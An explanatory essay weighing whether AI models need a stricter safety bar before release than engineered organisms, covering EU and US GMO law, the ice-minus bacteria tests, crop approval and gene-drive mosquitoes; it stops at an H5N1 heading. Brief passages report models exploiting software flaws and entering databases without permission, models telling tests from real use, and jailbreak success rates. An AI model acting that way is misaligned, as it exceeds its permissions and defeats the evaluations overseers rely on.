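# Should AI systems meet a higher safety bar before release than biotechnology?

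## What a safety bar before release consists of

A safety bar is what a developer must show before release, to whom, and how convincingly. Engineered organisms, drugs and AI models can all do harm that is hard to undo, yet governments require very different amounts of proof before each reaches the public. In the European Union, *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) requires anyone who wants to plant an engineered crop outdoors or spread an engineered microbe to notify a national authority and wait for its consent. US rules cover fewer organisms, but for those covered, a developer must also get a permit or notify the government. Most AI models, by contrast, are released when the company that built them decides they are ready.

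Whether AI should face a higher safety bar than biotechnology became a practical question in 2026. Some risks that used to be hypothetical have now been documented. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. In June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which offers developers a voluntary government review of their most capable models but does not authorise compulsory licensing. By October the resulting framework was still unpublished, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) treated it as a licence in practice. Bills in Congress would make evaluation before release compulsory, but none has become law, according to *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*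 (Tam).

### What counts as release

Release means making an organism, product or AI model available outside its makers' control. For organisms, EU law distinguishes deliberate release from contained use. A deliberate release is an intentional introduction into the environment without specific measures to limit contact with people and nature. Work done under such measures is contained use. A company that gives engineered maize seed to farmers, even free of charge, has put it on the market. Sending the same seed to another laboratory for work under strict containment does not count. The distinction matters because organisms breed and cross borders, and according to the EU directive on deliberate release, the effects may be irreversible.

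A drug is released when its maker is allowed to sell it to patients outside clinical trials. The maker can later stop shipments and recall unsold boxes, but not doses that patients have already taken.

A company can release an AI model in two ways, and it keeps far more control if it offers the model over the internet than if it publishes the model's weights (the learned parameters that make it work). When it offers the model over the internet, the weights stay on computers it controls, so it can watch for misuse, add filters or switch the service off. When it publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, the developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

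### Frontier models and how developers test them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train a very large neural network on a huge body of text, usually starting with the task of predicting the next word or piece of a word, and then train it further to be useful. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers don't program the model's abilities one by one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) centres its case for regulation on the risk that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Theory of mind, the capacity to work out what another person believes, is an early example of an ability that nobody deliberately engineered, though it is harmless in itself. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave classic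 theory-of-mind questions to two OpenAI models. GPT-3, from 2020, got 40% of them right, and its successor GPT-4 got 95%. Developers and users can also discover abilities after release, as they find ways to get more out of a finished model, such as letting it compute for longer before it answers.

Developers therefore have to test what their models can do. In capability tests, they set the model tasks such as finding flaws in software or answering expert questions about pathogens. Some studies measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Testers also try to get past the safeguards, which are the refusal training and filters that should stop the model from giving harmful help. A method that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Skilled attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, according to the second key update of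 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If each attempt were independent, that would mean a success rate of only about 7% per try, so the same safeguard can look strong or weak depending on how many attempts testers assume an attacker will make. Test results also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release, and the 2026 edition reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. If a test finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the testers may have failed to bring it out.

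### The five parts of a bar

A safety bar has five parts: what triggers a review, who carries the burden of proof, what evidence counts, who decides, and what anyone can do after release.

The trigger for review comes first because a product that never triggers a review faces no bar, however strict the review would have been. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) regulates certain engineered organisms that may pose a risk to plants, according to its *Biotechnology Regulatory Services* page. A developer who is unsure whether an organism is covered can file an "Am I Regulated?" inquiry. If the answer is no, the agency's biotechnology rules do not apply to that organism, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The EU's trigger depends instead on technique. It covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered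 in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination, with exemptions for some older methods.

Neither kind of trigger is easy to apply to AI, because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the amount of computing power used in training, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", based on classified tests of hacking ability. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would presumably not be covered.

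The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An EU authority may consent to the release of an organism only once it is satisfied that the release will be safe, so the developer has to wait if the studies are ambiguous. This follows the precautionary principle, the view that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to leave a possibly serious danger unregulated. By contrast, under the American executive order, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before they pass it to other trusted partners, and nothing in the order stops the release if the examiners are still unsure after that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, but released them with additional safeguards. That may have been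 the right decision, but an authority applying the EU's test for organisms could have consented only if it was satisfied that the safeguards were good enough.

As evidence, an EU applicant must file a technical dossier with a full environmental risk assessment. An engineered organism also needs satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems its use could affect before it can go on the market. For AI, the evidence comes mostly from the tests described above. Whoever weighs that evidence can also consider a release's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what existing tools already make possible.

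The decision can lie with the developer, a public authority, or somewhere in between. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside experts to examine models, and doubted that self-regulation would be enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a middle course, "trust but verify", which they find in California's frontier AI law. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The reason for trusting companies is that they have much of the technical expertise.

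The last part of a safety bar covers what can happen after release, including monitoring, repairs and withdrawal. EU consent to market a genetically modified organism comes with a monitoring plan and a duty to keep the product traceable, and a first consent lasts for a fixed period. The directive also states the aim of being able to retrieve organisms "in the event of severe risk", but does not explain how this would be done for pollen.

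A safety bar can be high in some parts and low in others. Suppose a country sends every engineered pond alga to a panel of independent biologists, who work from a ten-page summary written by the firm. If the panel has not demonstrated a danger within 30 days, the firm may stock the ponds, and nobody takes samples afterward. This bar is high on its trigger, which catches every alga, and on who decides. It is low on the burden of proof, the evidence and the follow-up. A minister could truthfully tell parliament that every engineered alga gets an independent review, even though the review would miss most problems.

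### Four meanings of "higher"

Raising that country's bar could mean any of four things. The panel could demand more evidence, such as results from two seasons in a fenced pond. It could tolerate less risk. It could step in earlier, before the firm grows the alga in outdoor tanks. Or the country could give both the testing and the judgement to people with fewer ties to the firm.

Requiring more evidence and tolerating less risk are different ways to raise a safety bar, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose each trial of a product either causes harm or does not, and the trials are independent. If the rate of harm is *p* per trial, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 needs enough harmless trials to push that chance below 5%, which takes about 3,000. Raising the confidence to 99% for the same rate requires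 more evidence, about 4,600 harmless trials. Keeping 95% confidence but tolerating a rate of only 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. These figures assume that the trials resemble real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, that assumption fails, and running more tests of the same kind does not fix the problem.

A safety check can come earlier without changing the confidence or the tolerated rate. An AI model could be checked before training, before the company's own staff use it, before selected partners get it, or before the public does. A single check at public release would not cover contained use before then. Under the "step by step" principle in EU law on genetically modified organisms, the developer loosens containment and increases scale gradually, and only if the results of the earlier steps show that the next one can be taken. AI companies do a version of this staged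 release when they give partners early access.

Independence matters most when results are ambiguous, because a company with a launch date has a reason to interpret them favorably. But an independent judge who sees only the company's own tests is in the same position as the pond panel. Real proposals can also include some of the four demands without the others. "Trust but verify" proposes more independent checking but lets companies design the practices they will be held accountable for, and someone could reasonably support that while opposing a fixed limit on risk.

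### Safety cases

Other industries have a standard way to present the evidence, called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal beginnings to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers often lay out a safety case as a diagram, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it, and arguments that connect each claim to test results or design records. The regulator sets the goal, and the developer has to argue that its system meets it. This approach suits AI because nobody has yet written a reliable checklist for it. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

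Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think the AI versions share the name but lack much of the method. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This is a serious gap because a low score on a hacking test supports the claim only if the test was as hard as a real attack and the testers drew out everything the model could do.

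Their larger complaint is that most AI safety cases start once the model is finished and argue that testers found nothing wrong with it, whereas a proper safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering choices made throughout development, not because they failed to crash in tests. A case that ignores those choices risks becoming "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision someone has already made. The criticism is fair, but aircraft engineers can calculate why a wing holds, while the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood. That is true even if developers document how they chose the training data and remove material on weapons from it. Even a safety case that began on the first day would therefore have to rely on tests more heavily than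 an aircraft maker's does.

### Approval before harm, liability after it

All of this assumes that somebody checks the product before release. Prior approval makes that check compulsory, so the product stays off the market until an authority approves it. Liability and recall apply after release. Liability lets a court make a company pay for the damage it caused, and that prospect gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand. It doesn't require officials to predict the harm or delay a useful product while they look for it. A recall withdraws the product once the danger is known.

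An approval authority can block or delay something that would have helped people, and those people may never find out. Liability needs a victim who can trace the injury to its source and a company rich enough to pay, so it is weakest where the damage would be largest. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, favored approval in the November 2026 Guardian interview reported in Booth (2026), *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*. His example, which Tom's Guide quotes in *We would have been better off never developing it*, was thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects, and lawsuits came too late for the children it had injured.

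Most real systems mix the two. EU law on organisms requires consent before release and monitoring afterward, with penalties for anyone who releases without permission. The American executive order combines voluntary review with an instruction to prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This threatens misusers with punishment but leaves developers' liability unchanged. The US government has also used something close to a recall. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic could comply because it still controlled access to the model. If it had published the weights, copies would have kept running on other people's machines.

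## Engineered microbes and crops

Molecular biologists set a safety bar for engineered organisms before any government did. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried about what would happen if a gut bacterium carrying tumor virus genes or a new resistance to antibiotics escaped a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments. Many scientists protested, but all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

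The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. After four days, most of the scientists agreed that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more tightly sealed the laboratory had to be, and for some experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976. They prohibited experiments that would deliberately release an organism containing recombinant DNA. But the guidelines bound only people with NIH money, so a company without it could legally ignore them.

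The ban on releases lasted two years. In 1978 NIH director Donald Fredrickson changed the guidelines to let the agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee consider releases case by case, according to EBSCO's *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*. The NIH kept revising the guidelines every few months while funding experiments on the risks. Nobody had yet carried out an authorized release, so the committee would have to judge the first proposals on laboratory evidence.

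### The ice-minus bacteria

Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the proposal that became the test case. He wanted to protect crops from frost. Some common bacteria, including *Pseudomonas syringae*, make a protein that ice crystals form around. Without those bacteria, water on a leaf can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing. Lindow deleted the gene for the protein and planned to put the altered "ice-minus" bacteria on plants before the ordinary kind could settle there. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, developed a version for strawberries called Frostban, which it hoped would protect the plants from frost down to about −5°C.

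This was a mild change, since Lindow had removed a gene rather than added one, and most bacteria that live on plants can't seed ice. A careful reviewer could still ask whether the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones far beyond the field. Some scientists also suspected that ice-forming bacteria help form rain when wind carries them into the clouds.

The NIH committee approved a revised version of Lindow's proposal in April 1983. That September the Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued to stop the experiment, with two other environmental groups and two individuals. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1970 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In May 1984 a federal judge blocked Lindow's experiment and barred the NIH from approving any other release. The D.C. Circuit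 upheld the block on the experiment in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) but lifted the general ban as too broad. Lindow had to wait until the NIH had done a proper environmental assessment.

The judges found that the NIH had not investigated enough to know whether ice-minus bacteria were dangerous. Their opinion quotes a congressional report that called the risk of such releases "low probability, high consequence". A committee of specialists can easily approve a risk like that, because on any single proposal it will almost certainly turn out to be right. The environmental law lets an agency accept a risk but requires it to publish its reasons so the public can check them. So the court demanded more evidence from the NIH without telling it to tolerate less risk.

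Advanced Genetic Sciences took its strawberry version to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which treated the bacteria as a pesticide. In February 1985 the agency told the company that it would need a permit and asked for more data. The EPA (1985) granted the permit that November after consulting other agencies, outside scientists and Rifkin's foundation. It concluded from the company's data that few bacteria would drift out of the plot, that those few would have no advantage over the natural ones, and that neither altered strain caused plant disease. The test would be small. Workers would spray 2,400 strawberry plants with ten liters of water containing about 8 trillion bacteria, or more than 3 billion per plant, on a fifth of an acre surrounded by 15 meters of bare soil. An EPA observer would watch, and monitors would take samples inside and outside the plot for up to a year or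 more.

Some of the company's safety data came from an unapproved release. In February 1985, the same month the EPA told it to get a permit, the company injected the bacteria into fruit trees on the roof of its headquarters without asking anyone, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. The EPA had authorized indoor tests. John Bedbrook, the company's research director, later told a House subcommittee that his researchers had not considered this a field test because they thought the trees would contain the bacteria. He conceded that they should have notified the agency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*. The EPA objected that bacteria could leak out in the sap and that insects feeding on it could spread them, according to Synapse's *Frosty plants* (2024). The company and the EPA disagreed about where contained use ended, and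 the company had acted on its own interpretation.

The EPA suspended the permit in March 1986 and fined the company $20,000 for documenting the tests falsely. It later reduced the charge to failing to report the test conditions adequately and dropped an allegation that the bacteria had made the trees ill. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), it also cut the fine to $13,000, which was very little for a company that expected its product to save farmers billions of dollars. The suspension and the loss of trust probably hurt the company more. Monterey County officials, whom the company had not consulted before choosing a strawberry field there, had already blocked the test.

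The company moved the experiment to Brentwood, east of San Francisco, and obtained a state permit as well as the federal one. The day before the test, a judge in Sacramento refused to stop it, finding "no credible evidence" that it could do harm, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*. The spraying took place on April 24, 1987, roughly five years after Lindow's first proposal, and lasted less than half an hour. Five days later, Lindow began his own test at Tulelake, near the Oregon border, with potato pieces coated in ice-minus bacteria. Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) describes towers that sampled the air and workers in protective suits. Trespassers uprooted about half the potatoes, and the scientists replanted them and guarded the field at night from a van.

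Monitors found few of the bacteria beyond the plots, and Lindow reported less frost damage on treated potatoes. A second strawberry test that December caused no problems. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that small outdoor tests carried little risk but wanted more oversight before large ones, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Little risk seen in moving genetic tests from lab to outdoors*. That was sensible, because a test on a fifth of an acre reveals little about what the same bacteria would do across a whole valley. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, was even more reassuring in 1989. Rifkin called its report "irresponsible public policy". By then federal agencies had issued about 80 permits for field tests of engineered organisms, mostly plants, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

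Frostban never reached the market. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reported that some analysts thought the controversy had frightened investors away. But regulation and protest don't fully explain why engineered microbes progressed slowly, since many also performed worse in real fields than in the laboratory.

### Two bars for crops

By the time of the Brentwood test, the US government had decided how to regulate future biotechnology products. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided the work among three existing agencies without creating new law. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers risks to plants, the EPA covers pesticides, including those that plants are engineered to produce, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers food and animal feed. The framework's central principle is that agencies should judge a product by its characteristics,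 not by the process that produced it. The FDA's review of foods from engineered plants is a voluntary consultation.

In practice, whether USDA reviews an engineered plant depends heavily on how it was made. USDA's plant health service, APHIS, has legal authority over plant pests, so an engineered plant usually needs review because its developer used a pest to make it. Many developers use *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that causes plant disease by inserting its own DNA into plants. They replace its disease genes with the genes they want. Duane Morris' *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026) describes soybeans that Mozza Foods engineered this way to contain cow's milk proteins. The soybeans need clearance because of the bacterium and some short sequences of pest DNA, not the milk proteins. If Mozza had made the same proteins with a method that involved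 no pest, USDA's rules might not have applied to the soybeans.

To free a plant from those rules, its developer must show APHIS, by petition, that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than the unmodified version. The petition must disclose any unfavorable information the developer knows of, or state that there is none. APHIS then takes public comments for 60 days and is supposed to answer within 180 days of receiving a complete petition, though it often takes longer. Pioneer Hi-Bred filed the other petition described by Duane Morris, for a maize it engineered to make an insecticidal protein from a fern. Pioneer submitted genome sequencing, five years of field tests and a 2024 trial at 12 sites, which found no significant difference from ordinary maize on 15 measures of how the crop grew.

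In the United States, federal oversight of engineered plants almost ends after approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, if APHIS concludes that a plant is not a pest, the agency must deregulate it and no longer has authority under the Plant Protection Act to regulate it. The EPA can still attach conditions to a plant that makes its own pesticide, but a soybean with a new nutritional trait may face no further federal monitoring.

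The EU's 2001 directive also puts the burden on the applicant, but it applies to nearly all genetically modified organisms, whatever their traits. Authorities examine each one case by case, so approval of one engineered maize does not cover another. Politics also plays a larger role, because member states vote on applications and, since 2015, have been able to ban their farmers from growing a crop even after the EU has approved it. For years European farmers have grown only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize called MON810. American farmers plant engineered varieties on the great majority of their maize and soybean land.

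The main international agreement is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which came into force in 2003. More than 170 countries have joined, but the United States has not. Before an engineered organism first crosses a border for release into the environment, the importing country must receive notice and has the right to decide whether to admit it, based on a risk assessment. Article 10 adds that a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm "shall not prevent" that country from acting to avoid or minimize it. A government may therefore refuse a seed without proving that it is dangerous, but it may also accept the seed while doubts remain. The EU directive gives its authorities less freedom to accept a seed under such doubts.

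### Exempting what a breeder could have made

Gene editing then posed a problem for both systems, since it can change a plant's own DNA without adding anything from another species. Sometimes a conventional breeder could have produced the same plant with enough time and luck, so it seems odd to regulate the edited plant and not the bred one. In 2020 USDA adopted the SECURE rule, which exempted such plants and gave others a faster review. The Congressional Research Service reported that those reviews took about 41 days on average and that small and medium-sized companies filed a substantial share of the applications. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and edited plants would now receive no oversight.

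Farm, food-safety and environmental groups sued, and in December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck the rule down in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). The court faulted USDA on two points. The agency had previously said it needed to consider whether engineered plants could become harmful weeds, but it dropped the idea without answering its own earlier concerns. It had also justified the exemption by claiming that conventional breeding raised no plant pest concerns, relying on a reassuring 1989 report from the National Research Council. USDA never addressed the conflict between that claim and a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in its own files, which had concluded that nobody should simply assume conventionally bred crops to be acceptable.

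The same judge let USDA stop requiring field-test data for every plant it reviewed. The 2002 study had objected to that too, but here the agency had acknowledged the objection and used 30 years of its own assessments to explain why it disagreed. The ruling therefore resembles the 1985 ice-minus decision. Both courts found that an agency had failed to show its reasoning, without finding that an organism was unsafe. USDA could adopt the same exemption again if it properly addressed the contrary evidence.

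The judge left in place the exemptions that at least 99 plants had already received, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. APHIS returned to its older system of permits and petitions for new plants in early 2025. It loosened the petition process that July, when it stopped preparing analyses under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that had delayed ice-minus.

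USDA still wants a lower bar. Its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) reported that decades of reviews had found no materially different risks in engineered plants and microbes than in conventional ones. The agency planned to propose new exemptions in July 2026 but had not published them by August 3, according to the National Law Review's *USDA’s 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (2026). In late November, developers were still filing petitions under the restored rules.

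Meanwhile, Europe has moved toward the exemption that the American court rejected. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited organisms fall under the 2001 directive. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) now creates separate rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques", mainly gene editing, and divides these plants into two categories. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* explains that category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. These plants will be exempt from most requirements for genetically modified organisms. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need authorization. Governments may ban farmers from growing them, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules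 for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

The regulation came into force on July 16, 2026, but most of it will apply only after a two-year implementation period (Brunton, 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as Mozza's soybean, will remain under the older, stricter law.

Europe's lawmakers had more freedom than USDA did, because a legislature can choose conventional breeding as its baseline, while an American agency has to justify that choice with evidence in its records. The scientific objection in both places is that a gene-edited plant no riskier than a conventional one may still carry some risk. In the 1960s, American breeders used ordinary crosses to produce the Lenape potato, then withdrew it after researchers found that it contained high levels of a natural toxin.

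### What approval costs and what has gone wrong

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, 2016) is the broadest review of engineered crops so far. Its committee examined more than 900 publications, covering two decades of commercial planting. It found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. Among other checks, the committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten such foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people mostly had not. It found no pattern suggesting harm, but warned that subtle or slow effects would be hard to detect.

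Many engineered crops tolerate the herbicide glyphosate, and farmers sprayed it so widely that resistant weeds became a major agricultural problem. Some insects also evolved resistance to the insecticidal proteins in engineered crops. A safety review of one plant can easily miss this sort of harm, which comes from managing millions of acres the same way for years.

Regulatory approval for engineered crops is expensive. In a 2011 survey for CropLife International, an industry association, the consultancy Phillips McDougall found that bringing a new engineered crop trait to market cost $136 million and took 13 years on average. Regulatory testing and registration accounted for about $35 million of that. In a 2022 survey, also for CropLife, the consultancy AgbioInvestor found a lower total cost of $115 million but a longer time of 16.5 years, and the regulatory share of the cost had risen from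 about a quarter to more than a third. These figures come from companies that would like approval to be cheaper, and they cover several countries, so they don't measure the cost of American or European rules alone. But even half the reported regulatory cost would be more than most university laboratories could afford, and it would be hard to recover on a minor crop such as cassava or plums.

The best-known failure is StarLink, a maize that the company Aventis engineered to make an insecticidal protein called Cry9C. The protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, as some food allergens do. The EPA could not rule out allergic reactions, so in 1998 it approved the maize only for animal feed and industrial use. Farmers and grain handlers were supposed to keep it out of the food supply. In September 2000 a laboratory hired by a coalition of environmental and consumer groups found StarLink DNA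 in supermarket taco shells. Food companies recalled around 300 products, even though StarLink grew on less than 1% of US maize land. Aventis gave up its registration and helped pay to buy back the crop.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested blood from people who believed the maize had made them ill and found no sign of an allergy to Cry9C. Scientific advisers to the EPA cautioned that the test could have missed cases. Reviewers had spotted the possible danger before release and asked for more evidence before allowing the maize in food. Their mistake was to approve a restriction that relied on thousands of farmers and grain elevators to keep two identical-looking kinds of maize apart. The EPA afterward stopped approving crops for feed unless it could also approve them for food.

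In 2006 an engineered rice from the LibertyLink line was found in the US food supply, although no regulator had cleared it for sale and its field trials had ended years before. Nobody showed that it had harmed anyone's health, but foreign buyers rejected American rice and prices fell. Bayer, the company responsible, later agreed to pay farmers $750 million. According to the Northern District of California, such contamination cases led APHIS to list possible improvements, including better records and plans for unauthorized releases. In 2008 Congress told APHIS to act on each issue in that list. A $750 million liability gives developers a far stronger reason to run field trials carefully than the $13,000 fine for the rooftop trees.

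### Was the bar too high, or did it work?

People who think the bar was needlessly high can point to most of this history. Lindow needed about five years to test bacteria with one gene missing, and the monitors found nothing alarming. The National Academies found no added danger to health after 20 years, and USDA says much the same about its own reviews. American breeders can release new conventional crops without federal approval, and cases like the Lenape potato have been rare, so it's hard to see why a similar plant should need years of review because of how it was made. If a disease-resistant crop arrives five years late, farmers also lose the benefit for five harvests.

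Others argue that little went wrong because the bar was there. A company that expects a regulator to ask about allergies has a reason to drop a risky design early, and a dropped design does not appear in the safety record. In the 1990s Pioneer added a Brazil nut gene to soybeans to make them more nutritious as animal feed. The company abandoned the soybean after tests showed that people with Brazil nut allergies react to the new protein. Without those tests, the soybean might have reached food as StarLink did. However, the example supports testing before release more clearly than compulsory approval, since the FDA's review of such foods was voluntary and Pioneer also had reason to fear lawsuits.

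The accident record isn't enough to fully separate these explanations, because nearly all engineered crops that reached the market had gone through some kind of review. Tracking the 99 or more plants that USDA exempted under its 2020 rule could eventually help, but they are recent and mostly resemble what breeders already make. For now, the evidence is good enough to justify quicker reviews of familiar traits in familiar crops. It is a much weaker reason to drop checks on new proteins in food, where testing before release caught a real allergen and StarLink showed how badly a restriction can fail after release.

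Some critics argued that no number of good harvests could justify even a tiny chance of global ruin. This argument is hard to apply to maize, which barely survives unless farmers plant it. It applies more easily to organisms engineered to spread by themselves, and decades of growing maize safely are poor evidence about their risks.

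## Gene drives, enhanced pathogens and mirror bacteria

Safety checks come earlier for organisms that could spread without limit than they do for crops. People argue about the first outdoor test of gene drive mosquitoes, and about whether to do the experiments that create enhanced flu viruses. Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, and the scientists most able to make them have asked everyone not to try.

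### Gene drives

An animal normally passes an engineered gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share to nearly 100%, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*.

Suppose 1% of the mosquitoes in a region carry one copy of an ordinary engineered gene that neither helps nor harms them. The share of carriers will stay near 1% in later generations. Now suppose every offspring of a carrier inherits the gene. A mosquito then lacks it only if both parents lacked it, and the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. So the share of carriers doubles to about 2% in the first generation. It reaches about 4% in the second, 47% in the sixth and more than 99% in the ninth.

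Starting with far fewer carriers makes little difference. If only one in 10,000 mosquitoes carries the drive at first, the share passes 99% after 16 generations instead of nine. Real drives would spread more slowly, because they can harm their carriers, mosquitoes mostly mate close to home, and some may evolve resistance. Even so, a small field test limits the danger much less than it did for the ice-minus bacteria, which the EPA could confine to a fifth of an acre.

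Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, wants to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria in Africa. One of its drives makes females sterile, so the population shrinks as the gene spreads. In December 2025 its researchers reported that a second version, which also produces mostly males, had wiped out caged populations without the mosquitoes developing resistance.

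In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies proposed testing gene drives in phases: preparation, laboratory work, controlled field research, staged release and continued monitoring. Each move to the next phase would depend on earlier results. The committee thought the evidence was then too weak to support any release, but endorsed laboratory research and tightly controlled field trials. The early phases work much as they would for a crop. News Ghana's *Inside the science* describes how researchers start with small cages, move to larger indoor enclosures that mimic natural conditions, and use mathematical models to predict how the gene would spread. The first outdoor step is the difficult one, because a field trial of a strong drive could turn into a full release.

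Target Malaria has approached that step by first releasing mosquitoes without a drive. On July 1, 2019, its team in Burkina Faso carried out Africa's first release of genetically modified mosquitoes, which the team describes in Springer Nature Communities' *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa*. The males were sterile, so they could not pass on the modification. The release let the team practice tracking mosquitoes in a village and let regulators practice judging an application, but it could not show how a drive would behave.

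The next release went slightly further, using fertile males that father mostly sons but still have no gene drive. Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved it in July 2025, and an ethics committee and the villages involved also agreed, according to Target Malaria. On August 11 the team released about 16,000 of the males in the village of Souroukoudingan, as Kupferschmidt (2025) reported in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*.

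A week later the government sealed the project's facilities, then ended the project nationwide and ordered the remaining samples destroyed, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, noted that officials gave no reasons in the announcement. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* later reported that the authorities had cited biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. The team had met every formal requirement, and the release had apparently gone as planned. But a local coalition had campaigned against it, and the government ended the project despite the agencies' approval.

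The government could stop this project by locking a building because the mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so the modification should fade from the wild population. If they had carried a working drive, the same order would have come too late, possibly for neighboring countries as well. The Cartagena Protocol lets a country refuse a shipment of engineered organisms, but mosquitoes can cross a border on their own.

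Conservationists are almost evenly split on whether anyone should take that risk. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, campaign groups and Indigenous peoples' organizations, voted on two motions. One called for a moratorium on releasing engineered wild organisms that can reproduce in nature, and IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) named gene drives. That motion failed by one vote, according to GMWatch's critical account, *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). The other established what IUCN (2025) calls the first global policy on synthetic biology and conservation. It passed with 88% of the vote, according to Revive & Restore's supportive account, *Innovation wins*. Neither vote could bind a government, but a moratorium would have made it harder to find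 a country willing to host a trial.

Nobody has yet released a gene drive mosquito. Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030, and researchers in Uganda are studying, in containment, a male-producing strain of its mosquitoes that has no drive. In June 2026 a separate Tanzanian project presented a drive designed to stop mosquitoes from transmitting malaria rather than to eliminate them, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026).

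Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, mostly in Africa. If a gene drive could prevent even a fifth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 120,000 more deaths. No engineered crop offers a benefit on that scale, so a strict bar could do much more harm for gene drives than for crops. Ifedayo Adetifa, who used to run Nigeria's disease control agency, told UA.News that African countries should assess the evidence and make the final decision themselves. He also asks who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. Some researchers are working on drives that would die out after a number of generations, which would give regulators a better answer to his last question.

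### The H5N1 dispute

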